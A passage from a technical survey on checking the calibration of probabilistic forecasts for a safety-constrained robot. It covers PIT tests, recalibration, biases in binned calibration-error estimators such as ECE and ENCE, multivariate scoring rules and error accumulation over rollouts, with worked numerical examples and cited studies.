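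- **Exceedance calibration:** the average of Gₜ⁻¹(Fₜ(x)) tends to x for every threshold x. To compute it, one takes the predicted probability of staying below x and finds the true quantile at that probability.
- **Marginal calibration:** the average of Fₜ(x) and the average of Gₜ(x) tend to the same limit for every x. Over many rounds, the predicted share of outcomes below x matches the actual share.

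In machine learning, "marginal" usually describes calibration averaged over the whole test distribution, as opposed to calibration for each input. That is much closer to what Gneiting and colleagues call probabilistic calibration. Their marginal calibration ignores which forecast went with which outcome and compares only the two overall distributions. (Below, "marginal" has the machine-learning sense again.)

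The three properties can occur in any combination. A forecaster who gets the sign of m wrong and always predicts N(−m, 1) has the second and third properties. In a safety setting, such a forecaster would predict low costs in dangerous states and high costs in safe ones. The fault is easy to see in the PIT histogram, because the 90% intervals cover only 54% of outcomes.

Gneiting and colleagues found no way to test exceedance calibration from data, but their notion of marginal calibration is easy to test. For each threshold x, the test subtracts the observed share of outcomes at or below x from the average predicted share. In their simulation, this difference was clearly nonzero for the unfocused forecaster and for Hamill's forecaster. The climatological forecaster passed both this test and the PIT test.

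A stronger requirement is auto-calibration, also called distribution calibration. Across all cases where the model issues a given predictive distribution, the outcomes must follow that distribution. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) gives the example of a Gaussian forecast: if its variance is σ², the outcomes must also have variance σ². Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused one both fail this requirement. Resin and colleagues warn that auto-calibration is very difficult, if not impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes, while uniformity of the PIT is easy to check but weak.

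Yes-or-no events, such as crossing the line, are an exception. Resin and colleagues note that the two requirements coincide for these events when the PIT values are randomised. But even auto-calibration does not rule out the climatological forecaster, because it issues the same distribution every time and the outcomes as a whole follow that distribution. Finding its errors requires grouping the cases by something other than the forecast, such as the robot's distance from the boundary.

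### A random spread that passes exactly

The climatological forecaster does not distinguish riskier cases from safer ones. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2022) describes a forecaster that does vary its stated uncertainty from case to case, but in a way unrelated to the actual uncertainty, and it still has a perfect calibration curve.

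The outcome y comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster draws a separate number z from the same Gaussian, independently of y and of the input. It then predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred at 0 with scale |z|. The proof that this forecaster passes is short:

1. The PIT value of y is C(y/|z|), where C is the cumulative distribution function of the Cauchy distribution with scale 1.
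2. Because the Gaussian is symmetric, y/|z| has the same distribution as y/z.
3. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussian variables has a Cauchy distribution with scale 1.
4. Applying C to a variable with that distribution gives a uniform result, so the PIT values are exactly uniform.

If |z| is 0.1, the predicted 95% quantile is 0.63, and the outcome exceeds it 26% of the time. If |z| is 1, the quantile is 6.3, and the outcome almost never exceeds it. An agent that judged its actions by these quantiles would accept or refuse them at random.

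The Cauchy distribution has no mean or variance, but the example doesn't seem to depend on this. Levi and colleagues say a similar example exists with Gaussian forecasts, although the distribution of the random spread then has no familiar form. Hamill's forecaster is further evidence that heavy tails aren't essential, since all of its forecasts are Gaussian.

### Why recalibration can always straighten the curve

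Constructed examples like these matter in practice because a common repair method can give almost any model a straight curve. Kuleshov and colleagues fit an increasing function R that converts each predicted probability into the frequency observed on held-out data, then replace every forecast F(y) with R(F(y)). For example, if only 80% of outcomes fall below their predicted 95% quantiles, R changes the label on those quantiles from 95% to 80%.

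Suppose the held-out data contain five outcomes with PIT values of 0.02, 0.10, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.99. The fractions of values at or below each one are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. These fractions increase with the PIT value, so an increasing function can match them exactly. After recalibration, the PIT values equal these fractions and the curve is straight. Any other five distinct values would have given the same result, so a straight curve on the data used to fit R is no evidence about the model.

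New data from the same source are a real test of R, but an easy one if the held-out set is large. Kuleshov and colleagues tried the method on eight public datasets. It reduced a neural network's test calibration score on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. A linear model's score fell on six and rose slightly on two.

This success is weak evidence that individual forecasts are calibrated, because R makes the same adjustment to all of them. Kuleshov and Deshpande illustrate this with a time series in which half of the points fall outside the model's 90% intervals. Relabeling the 99% intervals as 90% intervals brings coverage to 90%, but it widens the intervals everywhere. A method that also used each forecast's spread left the narrow intervals unchanged and widened only the wide ones.

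Levi and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the predicted spreads are pure noise. They generated 50,000 samples with inputs x between 0.1 and 1, and drew each outcome from a Gaussian with mean x and standard deviation x. They trained a network to predict the outcome, but drew each forecast's standard deviation at random between 1 and 10. They then recalibrated the forecasts on a separate set of 6,000 samples.

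The original forecasts would have failed the test because their spreads were far too large. Recalibration corrected the average spread, and the resulting curve was almost perfectly diagonal, but the stated standard deviations were still unrelated to the true ones.

An earlier version of the paper, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), reports that the recalibrated curve looked almost the same whether the network's standard deviations were properly learned or random, so the curve could not be used to tell a useful model from a useless one. The same thing happened with random uncertainties in a system that locates cars and pedestrians in road scenes.

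Levi and colleagues proposed the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) in response. It groups forecasts by predicted spread and compares that spread with the actual error in each group. Kuleshov and colleagues' recalibration method did well on this measure for the road scenes when the original uncertainties were informative. The criticism therefore applies much more to using the curve to test calibration than to recalibration itself.

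### The case for using the curve anyway

An ideal forecaster must produce uniform PIT values, so a clearly bent curve proves that something is wrong. The check takes one evaluation of F per transition, and the engineers don't have to choose groups of states or assume a Gaussian shape.

The calibration score is also fairly stable. With nine levels and independent transitions, a perfectly calibrated model scores 0.00017 on average with 10,000 transitions and 0.017 with 100. The model with half the true standard deviation scores about 0.11, which is clearly higher in both cases. A standard deviation that is only 10% too small adds about 0.003, which is easy to detect with 10,000 transitions but indistinguishable from sampling noise with 100.

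Experiments support this. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared four measures of uncertainty quality and found that the calibration score was the easiest to interpret and needed the fewest samples to stabilize. Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied the standard deviations of perfectly calibrated forecasts by 0.9. Scores based on coverage at several levels, including Kuleshov and colleagues' score, almost always detected the change, while proper scoring rules generally did not. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 samples, but the robot has only 100 near-constraint transitions.

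The same two studies also show the weakness that Levi and colleagues describe. When Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied the standard deviations by factors from 0.9 to 1.1, some coverage-based scores improved on some datasets. This is probably because forecasts that were too narrow offset others that were too wide, so whether a score improved or worsened was due to chance. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes more generally that measures computed over a whole test set do not directly assess individual forecasts.

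The quantile calibration score measures how often outcomes land beyond a quantile and ignores how far beyond it they land. In one of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues' tests, the training data left out the middle 30% of the input range, but the test data included it. An ensemble of five networks failed badly there, with an average negative log-likelihood of 36.4, compared with −1.6 for the true distribution, yet its calibration score was 0.0145. On another dataset, the outcomes clustered around two values and the ensemble predicted a single broad peak between them. Its negative log-likelihood was only 0.81, but its calibration score was worse, at 0.0229.

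## Expected calibration error and the biases of binning

The quantile calibration curve pools all the forecasts, so a forecast that is too low can offset one that is too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) limits this cancellation by comparing forecasts with outcomes within groups of similar forecasts. Researchers use it mostly for yes-or-no events, such as whether the robot crosses the line.

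The model's predicted probability of a crossing is f = 1 − F(0), the part of the predictive distribution that lies beyond the line. The true calibration error is the average gap between prediction and reality:

true error = E|P(crossing given f) − f|

The engineers cannot compute this directly, because few transitions share exactly the same f and each one shows only whether the robot crossed. They therefore sort the transitions into B bins with similar values of f and compute

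ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |ȳ_b − f̄_b|

where n_b is the number of transitions in bin b, ȳ_b is the fraction of them that ended in a crossing, and f̄_b is their average predicted probability. This estimate has two biases, which push it in opposite directions.

### Noise inflates the estimate

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions, all close to 0.5, and the engineers use 15 bins of equal size.

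1. Each bin holds 1,000/15, or about 67 cases.
2. The observed frequency in a bin has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/66.7), or 0.061.
3. The gap in each bin is roughly Gaussian with mean 0. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, which gives 0.049.
4. ECE averages 15 of these gaps, so its expected value is also 0.049.

The model has no calibration error at all, yet its ECE is about 5 percentage points. Taking absolute values causes this, because chance gaps above and below zero can no longer cancel. A formula from Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, gives the general result for bins of equal size:

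expected ECE of a calibrated model ≈ √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)B/n)

where p is the typical predicted probability. With the robot's 10,000 transitions, 15 bins and a crossing risk of 1%, the formula gives 0.003, nearly a third of the risk itself.

### Averaging inside a bin deflates it

Now suppose that in 99% of states the model predicts a crossing risk of 0.006 and the true risk is 0.001. In the other 1%, it predicts 0.01 and the true risk is 0.5. If all the states share one bin, ECE compares only two averages:

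average predicted risk = 0.99 × 0.006 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00604

average true risk = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

The measured error is 0.00005 with unlimited data, and noise would raise it to about 0.0005 with 10,000 transitions. The true error is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.49 = 0.00985, nearly 200 times the unlimited-data figure. The measured error is so small because the model slightly overstates the risk in thousands of safe states, which nearly cancels a fifty-fold understatement in the dangerous ones. A robot with a 5% limit on crossing risk would accept the action in every dangerous state.

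Such states can easily end up in the same bin. According to Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, the most popular version of ECE uses 15 bins of equal width. The lowest bin contains every prediction from 0 to 0.067, which may include nearly all of a cautious robot's predictions.

ECE can therefore be too high or too low. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) show in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that ECE's expected value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error.

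Estimating calibration error more accurately cannot solve the whole problem, because a model that predicted 0.00599 in every state would have a true calibration error of zero, like the climatological forecaster.

### Where to put the bins, and how many to use

Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal parts, regardless of how many predictions fall in each. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of predictions, so they are narrow where predictions are dense. On the robot's test set, the highest of 15 equal-mass bins would hold all 100 dangerous transitions and 567 safe ones. The average predicted risk in that bin is 0.007, and the true risk is 0.076. Ignoring noise, the ECE over all 15 bins is 0.0093, close to the true value of 0.00985.

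Even the true error looks harmless, because the dangerous states count for only 1% of the average. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.069. It shows the danger much more clearly, but it is also more sensitive to noise because it depends only on the most extreme bin.

Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias of several estimators by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten image classifiers, then generated new data from the curves, so they knew the true calibration error. Equal-mass bins had a smaller bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tested. The advantage was greatest when most predictions were bunched near one end of the scale. A robot's predicted violation risks are also likely to be bunched, but near 0 rather than 1.

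The number of bins involves a trade-off between the two biases. Futami and Fujisawa prove that, for equal-width bins, the expected total bias is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/n)

The first term accounts for averaging within bins and shrinks as B grows, while the second accounts for noise and grows with B. L limits how fast the true frequency can change with the predicted probability. The bound is lowest when B is proportional to the cube root of n. The bias then shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

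The cube-root rule gives the rate at which the number of bins should grow, but not the number to use for a particular robot. If L is 1 and n is 10,000, the best number is about 49, and even then the bound is 0.12, far larger than the risks in question. In the worked example, the true risk jumps from 0.001 to 0.5 while the prediction moves by only 0.004. L must therefore be at least 125, which raises the best number to about 770, but the engineers would have to know about the jump already to choose enough bins to find it.

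Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of bins from the data. Their "sweep" method increases the number of equal-mass bins until the observed frequencies no longer rise from bin to bin, then uses the last number for which they did. In the simulations based on real classifiers, its average absolute bias was about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The method relies on the true frequency of events rising with the predicted probability.

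That assumption is risky for rare states that barely appear in the model's training data. If the model in the example predicted 0.004 in the dangerous states instead of 0.01, two equal-mass bins would have crossing rates of 1.1% in the lower bin and 0.1% in the upper. These rates are in the wrong order, so the method would fall back to a single bin, where the two errors cancel almost exactly.

### Subtracting the noise

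Debiased estimators remove the inflation caused by noise. Meteorologists had already developed such a correction when Ananya Kumar and co-authors proposed it for machine-learning models in 2019. It works with squared gaps, and replaces the squared gap in each bin with

(ȳ_b − f̄_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)

The subtracted term estimates how much chance adds to the squared gap. In the example with 1,000 predictions near 0.5, chance adds about 0.00375 in each bin, and the correction subtracts the same amount on average. The corrected estimate can be negative on a particular test set.

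The correction assumes independent outcomes, so runs of correlated misses would make it too small. It also doesn't correct for averaging within bins. If all the states in the robot example share one bin, the debiased estimate is still close to zero. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, the debiased estimator was less biased than the sweep method for perfectly calibrated models, but the sweep method did better with realistic miscalibration.

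The choice of estimator can affect which model engineers deploy. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers, and judged the choices by an estimate of the true error from the fitted curves. The standard equal-width version led to the right choice for three classifiers, and the sweep version for seven.

Neither version worked well with little data. Detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases the error had to exceed 10 points to be detected reliably.

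### Estimators without bins

Cumulative methods avoid bins by keeping a running total. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, sort the cases by predicted probability and compute

C_k = (1/n) × Σ (y_j − f_j), summed over the first k cases

where y_j is 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise. For a calibrated model, C_k stays close to zero. One of their metrics is the largest absolute value of C_k, and another is its range, the maximum minus the minimum. The range equals the largest net error over any unbroken stretch of predicted probabilities.

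In the robot example, C_k falls to −0.00495 over the safe states, then rises to −0.00005 over the dangerous ones. The fault doesn't show in the final total, but it does show in the range, which is 0.00495. For a calibrated model with the same predictions, the range would average about 0.0012.

These metrics have no parameters to tune, and for calibrated models they shrink towards zero as the data grow. Their significance levels assume independent outcomes. They also measure something different from ECE. The range is only half the true error here because it captures either the safe stretch or the dangerous one, but not both. If the model's errors switched direction many times along the scale, every stretch would have a small net error, and the range could be much lower than the true error.

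Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the error from how much a correction would help on held-out data. For yes-or-no events, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the test set into five parts.
2. Use four parts to fit a recalibration function g, which converts each prediction f into a better estimate of the true risk.
3. For each case in the remaining part, record y − f if g(f) is above f, or f − y if it is below.
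4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the records.

The expected estimate equals the true calibration error if g always moves the prediction in the right direction, and it falls with every move in the wrong direction. On average, the estimate therefore never exceeds the true error, so noise no longer inflates it. However, it depends on how well g can learn the pattern of errors. In the robot example, a function that lowers the safe predictions and raises the dangerous ones gives 0.00985. A cruder function that lowers both gives 0.00005, which is as bad as using one bin.

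The same calculation can separate the two directions of error. For predictions below 0.5, the part that Berta and colleagues call overconfidence is the average amount by which the model understates the risk. In the example it is 0.0049. An engineer checking a safety limit would want this number reported separately.

Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 classifiers, replacing the real outcomes with simulated ones so that the true error was known. Their default version had a median estimate of 84% of the true error. Its accuracy was statistically tied with that of plain ECE using 15 equal-mass bins, so avoiding bins brought no clear gain for this measure. For squared calibration error, the default version was significantly more accurate than the debiased estimator, but its median estimate was only 37% of the true squared error.

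*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, by Chatterjee and Barber (2026), sorts the cases by f, multiplies each case's residual, y − f, by the next case's residual, and averages the products. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same f and independent noise, so on average the noise drops out of the product and leaves the square of the true gap.

In the robot example, the true squared error is 0.00243 and the ranking method's expected value is 0.00240. The method has no parameters to tune. Its expected value is never above the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the size of the test set and V is the total amount by which the calibration gap rises and falls along the scale. The method therefore relies on V being small relative to n.

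In simulations, the ranking method came closer to the true value than binned estimates that used four rules for choosing the number of bins. It also did well on four classifiers of product reviews, although the reference value there was a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

Every estimator needs some assumption of this kind. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a proof that, for any estimator, there is a data distribution for which the estimator's expected value is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, where c is any probability inside an interval that the predictions cover. At c = 0.5 this bound is 0.125, and more data does not reduce it.

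### Comparing predicted spread with actual error

When the outcome is a number, such as the overshoot, the engineers can sort forecasts by predicted standard deviation instead of predicted probability. Levi and colleagues call a model calibrated if, among all forecasts with standard deviation σ, the mean squared error is σ². The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) tests this with N bins of equal size:

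ENCE = (1/N) × Σ |RMV_j − RMSE_j| / RMV_j

RMV_j is the square root of the average predicted variance in bin j, and RMSE_j is the square root of the average squared error. If the model always predicts a standard deviation of 4 cm when the true value is 8 cm, ENCE is 100%. If it predicts 8 cm when the true value is 4 cm, ENCE is 50%. ENCE is therefore higher for overconfidence than for an equal degree of underconfidence, which suits a safety limit.

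ENCE detects the forecaster with random spreads that passed the quantile test, because that forecaster's errors are no smaller when its stated spread is small. ENCE doesn't detect a forecaster that gives every case the same spread, equal to the correct average. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted σ values divided by their mean, like the earlier ratio for interval widths. A high value doesn't prove that the predictions are good, because random spreads also vary.

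ENCE also ignores the direction of errors. The earlier model predicts a mean overshoot of −10 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm, when the true values are −8.2 and 3.6 cm. Its root mean squared error is √(3.6² + 1.8²), or 4.02 cm, so its ENCE is 0.6%, even though 9.2% of overshoots exceed its 95% quantile instead of 5%.

Other binned measures change what they compare inside each bin:

- **Z-variance error (ZVE)**, proposed by Pernot, divides each error by its own predicted standard deviation to get a z-score. In each bin, the variance v of the z-scores should be 1. ZVE is exp((1/N) × Σ |ln v_j|), so a perfect score is 1.
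- **Quantile calibration error (QCE)**, which Wibbeke and colleagues attribute to Küppers and co-authors, measures the coverage of a central interval in each bin and averages the absolute gaps from its nominal level. A huge error counts as one miss, however large it is.
- **Uncertainty calibration error (UCE)** compares mean squared error with mean predicted variance, without dividing by the variance. Bins with large variances can therefore dominate it.

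ZVE divides each error by its own predicted standard deviation. Suppose half the cases in a wide bin have a predicted standard deviation of 2 cm and a true one of 8 cm, and the other half have the reverse. RMV and RMSE are both 5.8 cm, so the bin adds nothing to ENCE, but the variance of the z-scores is about 8 instead of the 1 expected from calibrated predictions.

### ENCE grows with the number of bins

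Noise inflates ENCE just as it inflates ECE. With Gaussian errors and k cases in a bin, the relative standard error of the RMSE is about 1/√(2k). Multiplying by √(2/π) gives the average absolute gap, 1/√(πk). With M cases in N bins, k is M/N, so a perfectly calibrated model has

ENCE ≈ √(N/(πM))

Pernot found by simulation that the ENCE of a calibrated model grows with the square root of N. With 5,000 cases in 36 bins, it is about 5%. When a model is badly miscalibrated, however, most of its bins err in the same direction, and ENCE hardly changes with N.

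The noise can hide miscalibration in rare states. Suppose the model predicts a standard deviation of 4 cm for all 10,000 of the robot's transitions. This is correct for 9,900 of them, but the true standard deviation is 7 cm for the 100 near the boundary. If those 100 are spread evenly over ten bins, the expected ENCE is about 2.0%, compared with 1.8% for a perfectly calibrated model.

To avoid depending on a single choice of N, Pernot proposes computing ENCE for many values of N, plotting the results against √N, and fitting a straight line. The line's intercept at √N = 0 estimates the calibration error without the noise. For a calibrated model, the intercept's 95% confidence interval should include 0, or 1 if ZVE is used instead of ENCE.

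He applied the test to 13,885 predictions of molecular energies. The original researchers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins and considered it low. The intercept was 1.9%, with a standard error of 0.3 points, so some of the 5% was calibration error, but less than half. Two sets of predictions about materials had intercepts of 6% and 7% after recalibration.

The test needs a lot of data. Pernot recommends at least 30 cases per bin, so with 100 near-constraint transitions the engineers could use at most three bins. Pernot also leaves out the smallest values of N when they depart from the line, which left only six points for one of the materials datasets. The points come from the same predictions, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent may be too narrow.

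The binned estimate can also depend on the order of the data. Some recalibration methods give many cases exactly the same standard deviation, and the order of these tied cases determines which bin they enter. Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, examined the same molecular predictions, which had only 138 distinct standard deviations. With 50 bins, ENCE was 6.3% in the original order and 33% when he sorted tied cases by the size of their errors.

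That is a worst case, and random reordering changed ENCE by only about 0.4 points. But the intercept test rejected calibration in the original order and accepted it in about 8% of random orders for ENCE and 34% for ZVE.

### Heavy tails

Squared errors are very sensitive to a few extreme cases. A robot that usually stops within a few centimetres of its predicted position but occasionally slides or hits something will have many small errors and a few enormous ones. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) studies how such distributions affect two checks of average calibration. One compares RMSE with RMV over the whole test set, and the other checks whether the mean squared z-score is 1.

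He simulated calibrated datasets of 5,000 cases and computed 95% confidence intervals by resampling, so about 95% of the datasets should have passed each check. When the predicted variances had very heavy tails, fewer than 80% passed the comparison of RMSE with RMV, while 95% still passed the z-score check. When the errors had heavy tails even relative to their predicted spreads, the pass rate fell to about 65% for both checks. The intervals were too narrow because most resamples contained too few of the rare extremes.

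Real data had the same problem. The two checks disagreed on five of nine published datasets, all of which had already been recalibrated, and on more than half of another 33. In one of the 33, five outlying errors raised the mean squared z-score to about 820, when it should have been 1. The dataset still passed because the outliers also made the confidence interval extremely wide.

Pernot expects ENCE to be affected as well. Sorting by predicted standard deviation groups similar variances together, which removes most of the problem with the variances, but each bin can still contain extreme errors. He considers prediction intervals or full distributions the most promising alternative. Coverage is less sensitive to extreme errors because each miss counts only once, whatever its size.

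### When the metrics disagree

Wibbeke and colleagues tested how far common metrics agree. They trained an ensemble of five networks on each of 26 datasets, 16 real and 10 synthetic, and ranked the resulting models with each metric. On the real data, proper scoring rules such as the CRPS produced similar rankings to one another. Metrics based on bins or probability levels, including QCE and the quantile calibration score, also produced similar rankings to one another, though ENCE agreed more weakly. The rankings from the two families were partly reversed, and the model for one dataset ranked as highly reliable under proper scoring rules but last under the other family.

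Some of this disagreement is expected, because each model belonged to a different dataset and a proper score depends on how noisy the outcome is, while a calibration metric does not. A well-calibrated model of a very noisy outcome should do badly on a proper score but well on a calibration metric.

Comparing metrics within each dataset gives stronger evidence that they disagree. Wibbeke and colleagues recalibrated the models for the real datasets with four methods and checked whether each metric changed by more than 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse. A developer could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing which metric to report.

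The study recommends ENCE because it consistently detected deliberate faults and, in the authors' view, needs no hyperparameters. In the hardest test, the authors distorted both the means and standard deviations of simulated forecasts. ENCE scores correctly got worse on nearly all the datasets, while scores from other metrics in its family improved on about half.

But the design of these tests favours ENCE. The simulation drew each prediction from a Gaussian centred on the known outcome, instead of drawing the outcome from the forecast. This guarantees that squared errors match the predicted variances, which is what ENCE measures, but not that the outcomes follow the forecast distributions. Shrinking such a prediction towards zero also shrinks its added noise, which can make it more accurate. Several proper scoring rules improved when the researchers multiplied every mean by 0.9, and this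 may have reflected a real improvement in the predictions.

The 3% threshold also favors metrics whose ideal value is zero. If Gaussian forecasts have standard deviations that are 10% too small, the average CRPS rises by 0.3%, too little to pass the threshold. With 10,000 cases in ten bins, the same error raises ENCE from about 1.8% to 11%.

On the synthetic datasets, whose outcomes had no noise, ENCE had weak to moderate negative correlations with most other metrics, including those in its own family. One possible reason is that ENCE divides by the predicted spread, so a tiny absolute error can become a large relative error when the model is nearly certain. The result makes it hard to call ENCE dependable, but does not prove it wrong, because nobody knows the correct ranking of these models.

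ENCE also requires choosing the number of bins. Wibbeke and colleagues used 10 and saw no substantial change with 7 or 15. This is compatible with Pernot's objection, because ENCE's growth with the square root of the number of bins matters mainly for models that are already close to calibrated. For a perfectly calibrated model, going from 7 to 15 bins raises ENCE by 46%.

ENCE is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same data with the same bins than for showing that one model is calibrated. To judge a single value, the engineers can compare it with ENCE values from simulated data for which the predictions are calibrated, as they can with the reliability term of a proper score. Wibbeke and colleagues suggest about 100 cases per bin, which they call an educated guess. At that size, the robot's near-constraint transitions would fill one bin.

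## Calibration over many state variables and many time steps

All the checks so far test one number at one time step. But a planner predicts several state variables together, such as position, heading and speed. It then feeds the prediction back into the model and repeats this for many steps before it chooses an action. Each variable can pass every one-step test even when the combined prediction is badly wrong.

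### Joint coverage

Suppose a state has ten variables with independent errors, and each variable lands inside its own 90% interval 90% of the time. All ten land inside their intervals at once only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

Correlation between the errors changes this figure. If the ten errors always rise and fall together, the variables all miss at the same time and joint coverage is 90%. With Gaussian errors and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it is 51%. Joint coverage is 0% if each variable misses in a different tenth of the cases. Per-variable coverage of 90% is therefore compatible with any joint coverage from 0% to 90%.

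One remedy is the union bound, which limits the chance that at least one of several events happens to at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that at least one of ten 99% intervals misses is therefore at most 10%, whatever the correlations. The drawback is that the intervals are wider, since a Gaussian 99% interval is 57% wider than a 90% interval.

Correlation also matters when the cost depends on several variables. Suppose the error in the robot's predicted overshoot is the sum of two errors, one from its position and one from its heading, each with a standard deviation of 3 cm. If they are independent, the overshoot's standard deviation is 4.2 cm and its 95% quantile is 7.0 cm above the mean. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation is 5.7 cm and the quantile is 9.4 cm above the mean. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*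 (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of a manager choosing which solar plants to run. A forecast that ignores the correlation between plants could lead the manager to pick plants all in one area, where the same clouds cover them.

Some dynamics models leave out these correlations. For example, Chua and colleagues describe a network that outputs only a mean and a variance for each state variable. An ensemble of these networks can restore some of the correlations, because a network that predicts a higher speed than the others may also predict a position further ahead.

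### Joint regions and multivariate scores

A joint region is a set that should contain all the variables at once with a stated probability. For a Gaussian forecast with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances and correlations, the usual region is an ellipsoid based on the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

With ten variables, D² should average 10 and be at most 16.0 in 90% of cases. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) uses this distance to check the joint calibration of weather forecasts.

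The average of D² can be misleading, so engineers should look at its whole distribution. If a model of ten variables has the right variances but ignores a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, D² still averages exactly 10, but the model's 90% region contains only about 85% of outcomes.

The energy score extends the CRPS to several variables by replacing absolute differences with distances:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

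Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, as in the CRPS. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the energy score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. The variogram score instead compares the differences between pairs of variables:

VS = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The engineer chooses the weights wᵢⱼ and the power p. This score is proper but not strictly proper. For example, adding 5 to every predicted variable leaves the score unchanged, so it can only supplement the per-variable checks.

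The variogram score is much more sensitive to a wrong correlation than the energy score. Suppose two Gaussian variables have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a forecast gets each variable's distribution right but assumes independence. Its expected energy score is 0.868, only 3% worse than the true forecast's 0.843. Its expected variogram score with p = 0.5 is 2.4 times the true forecast's. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) also finds that the energy score is only weakly sensitive to wrong correlations.

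A large average change is less useful if the score also varies a lot from case to case. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) therefore compared how well four scores identified the correct model of financial data. The energy score generally discriminated worst, and the variogram score with p = 0.5 had the lowest error rate. But no score is safe to use alone. When Marcotte and colleagues tested five common scoring rules against 19 types of forecasting error, some basic errors generally went undetected at realistic sample sizes.

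*Learning joint predictive distributions* also describes a test of whether a model's learned correlations improve its forecasts. The test keeps each variable's variance fixed, replaces the learned correlations with zeros or with fixed values estimated from the training data, and scores the forecasts again. If the scores don't get worse, the test has detected no benefit from the learned correlations.

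### Errors over a rollout

The calibration curve that Malik and colleagues use for dynamics models tests single-step predictions from recorded states. In a rollout, only the first state is real. The model predicts the next state from it, then makes each later prediction from the previous one. These predicted states may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

The system's own dynamics can also magnify or shrink an early error. If the dynamics multiply any deviation by 1.1 at each step, an error of 1 cm at the first step becomes 9.8 cm by the 25th. If the factor is 0.9, the error shrinks to 0.08 cm.

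Errors add up even without magnification, and how fast depends on whether they have a common cause. Suppose the agent has a limit on its total cost over 25 steps, and the error in each step's predicted cost is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

- If the errors are independent, their variances add. The total has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5.
- If one cause produces the same error at every step, the total error is 25 times the step error, so its standard deviation is 25.

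A planner that assumes independent errors puts the 95% quantile of the total at 1.645 × 5 = 8.2 above the predicted mean. If the errors are fully shared, 8.2 is only a third of a standard deviation, and the total exceeds that quantile 37% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of steps raises the standard deviation to 9.2, and the total then exceeds the quantile 19% of the time.

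One-step tests cannot distinguish these cases, because each step's error has the same distribution in all of them. This holds only if the shared error varies between trajectories, as when the floor is wet in some episodes and dry in others. If a model underestimates the cost by the same amount in every episode, a PIT histogram of single steps can reveal the bias.

Shared errors can also reduce the risk. Suppose the limit applies at every step, and each step has a 5% chance of a violation. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 25 steps is 72%. If the errors are fully shared, it is only 5%, because all the violations occur in the same trajectories. A planner that wrongly assumes independence therefore takes too much risk when the limit is on a total, and is too cautious when the limit applies at every step.

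*Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) recommends scoring the whole path, with the time steps as the variables of an energy or variogram score. A good CRPS at each step combined with a poor energy score would then indicate that the dependence over time is wrong. Since the energy score reacts so weakly to dependence, engineers with a limit on total cost have a more direct test:

1. Take a recorded trajectory of 25 steps and roll the model out 1,000 times from its first state, using the recorded actions.
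2. Add up the cost in each rollout.
3. Find the fraction of simulated totals at or below the real total, which is its PIT value.
4. Repeat for other trajectories and check that the PIT values are uniform.

This takes a lot of data. The robot's 10,000 transitions contain at most 400 separate 25-step stretches, so the coverage of the 95% quantile has a standard error of at least 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for single steps.

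### Redrawing or keeping the ensemble member

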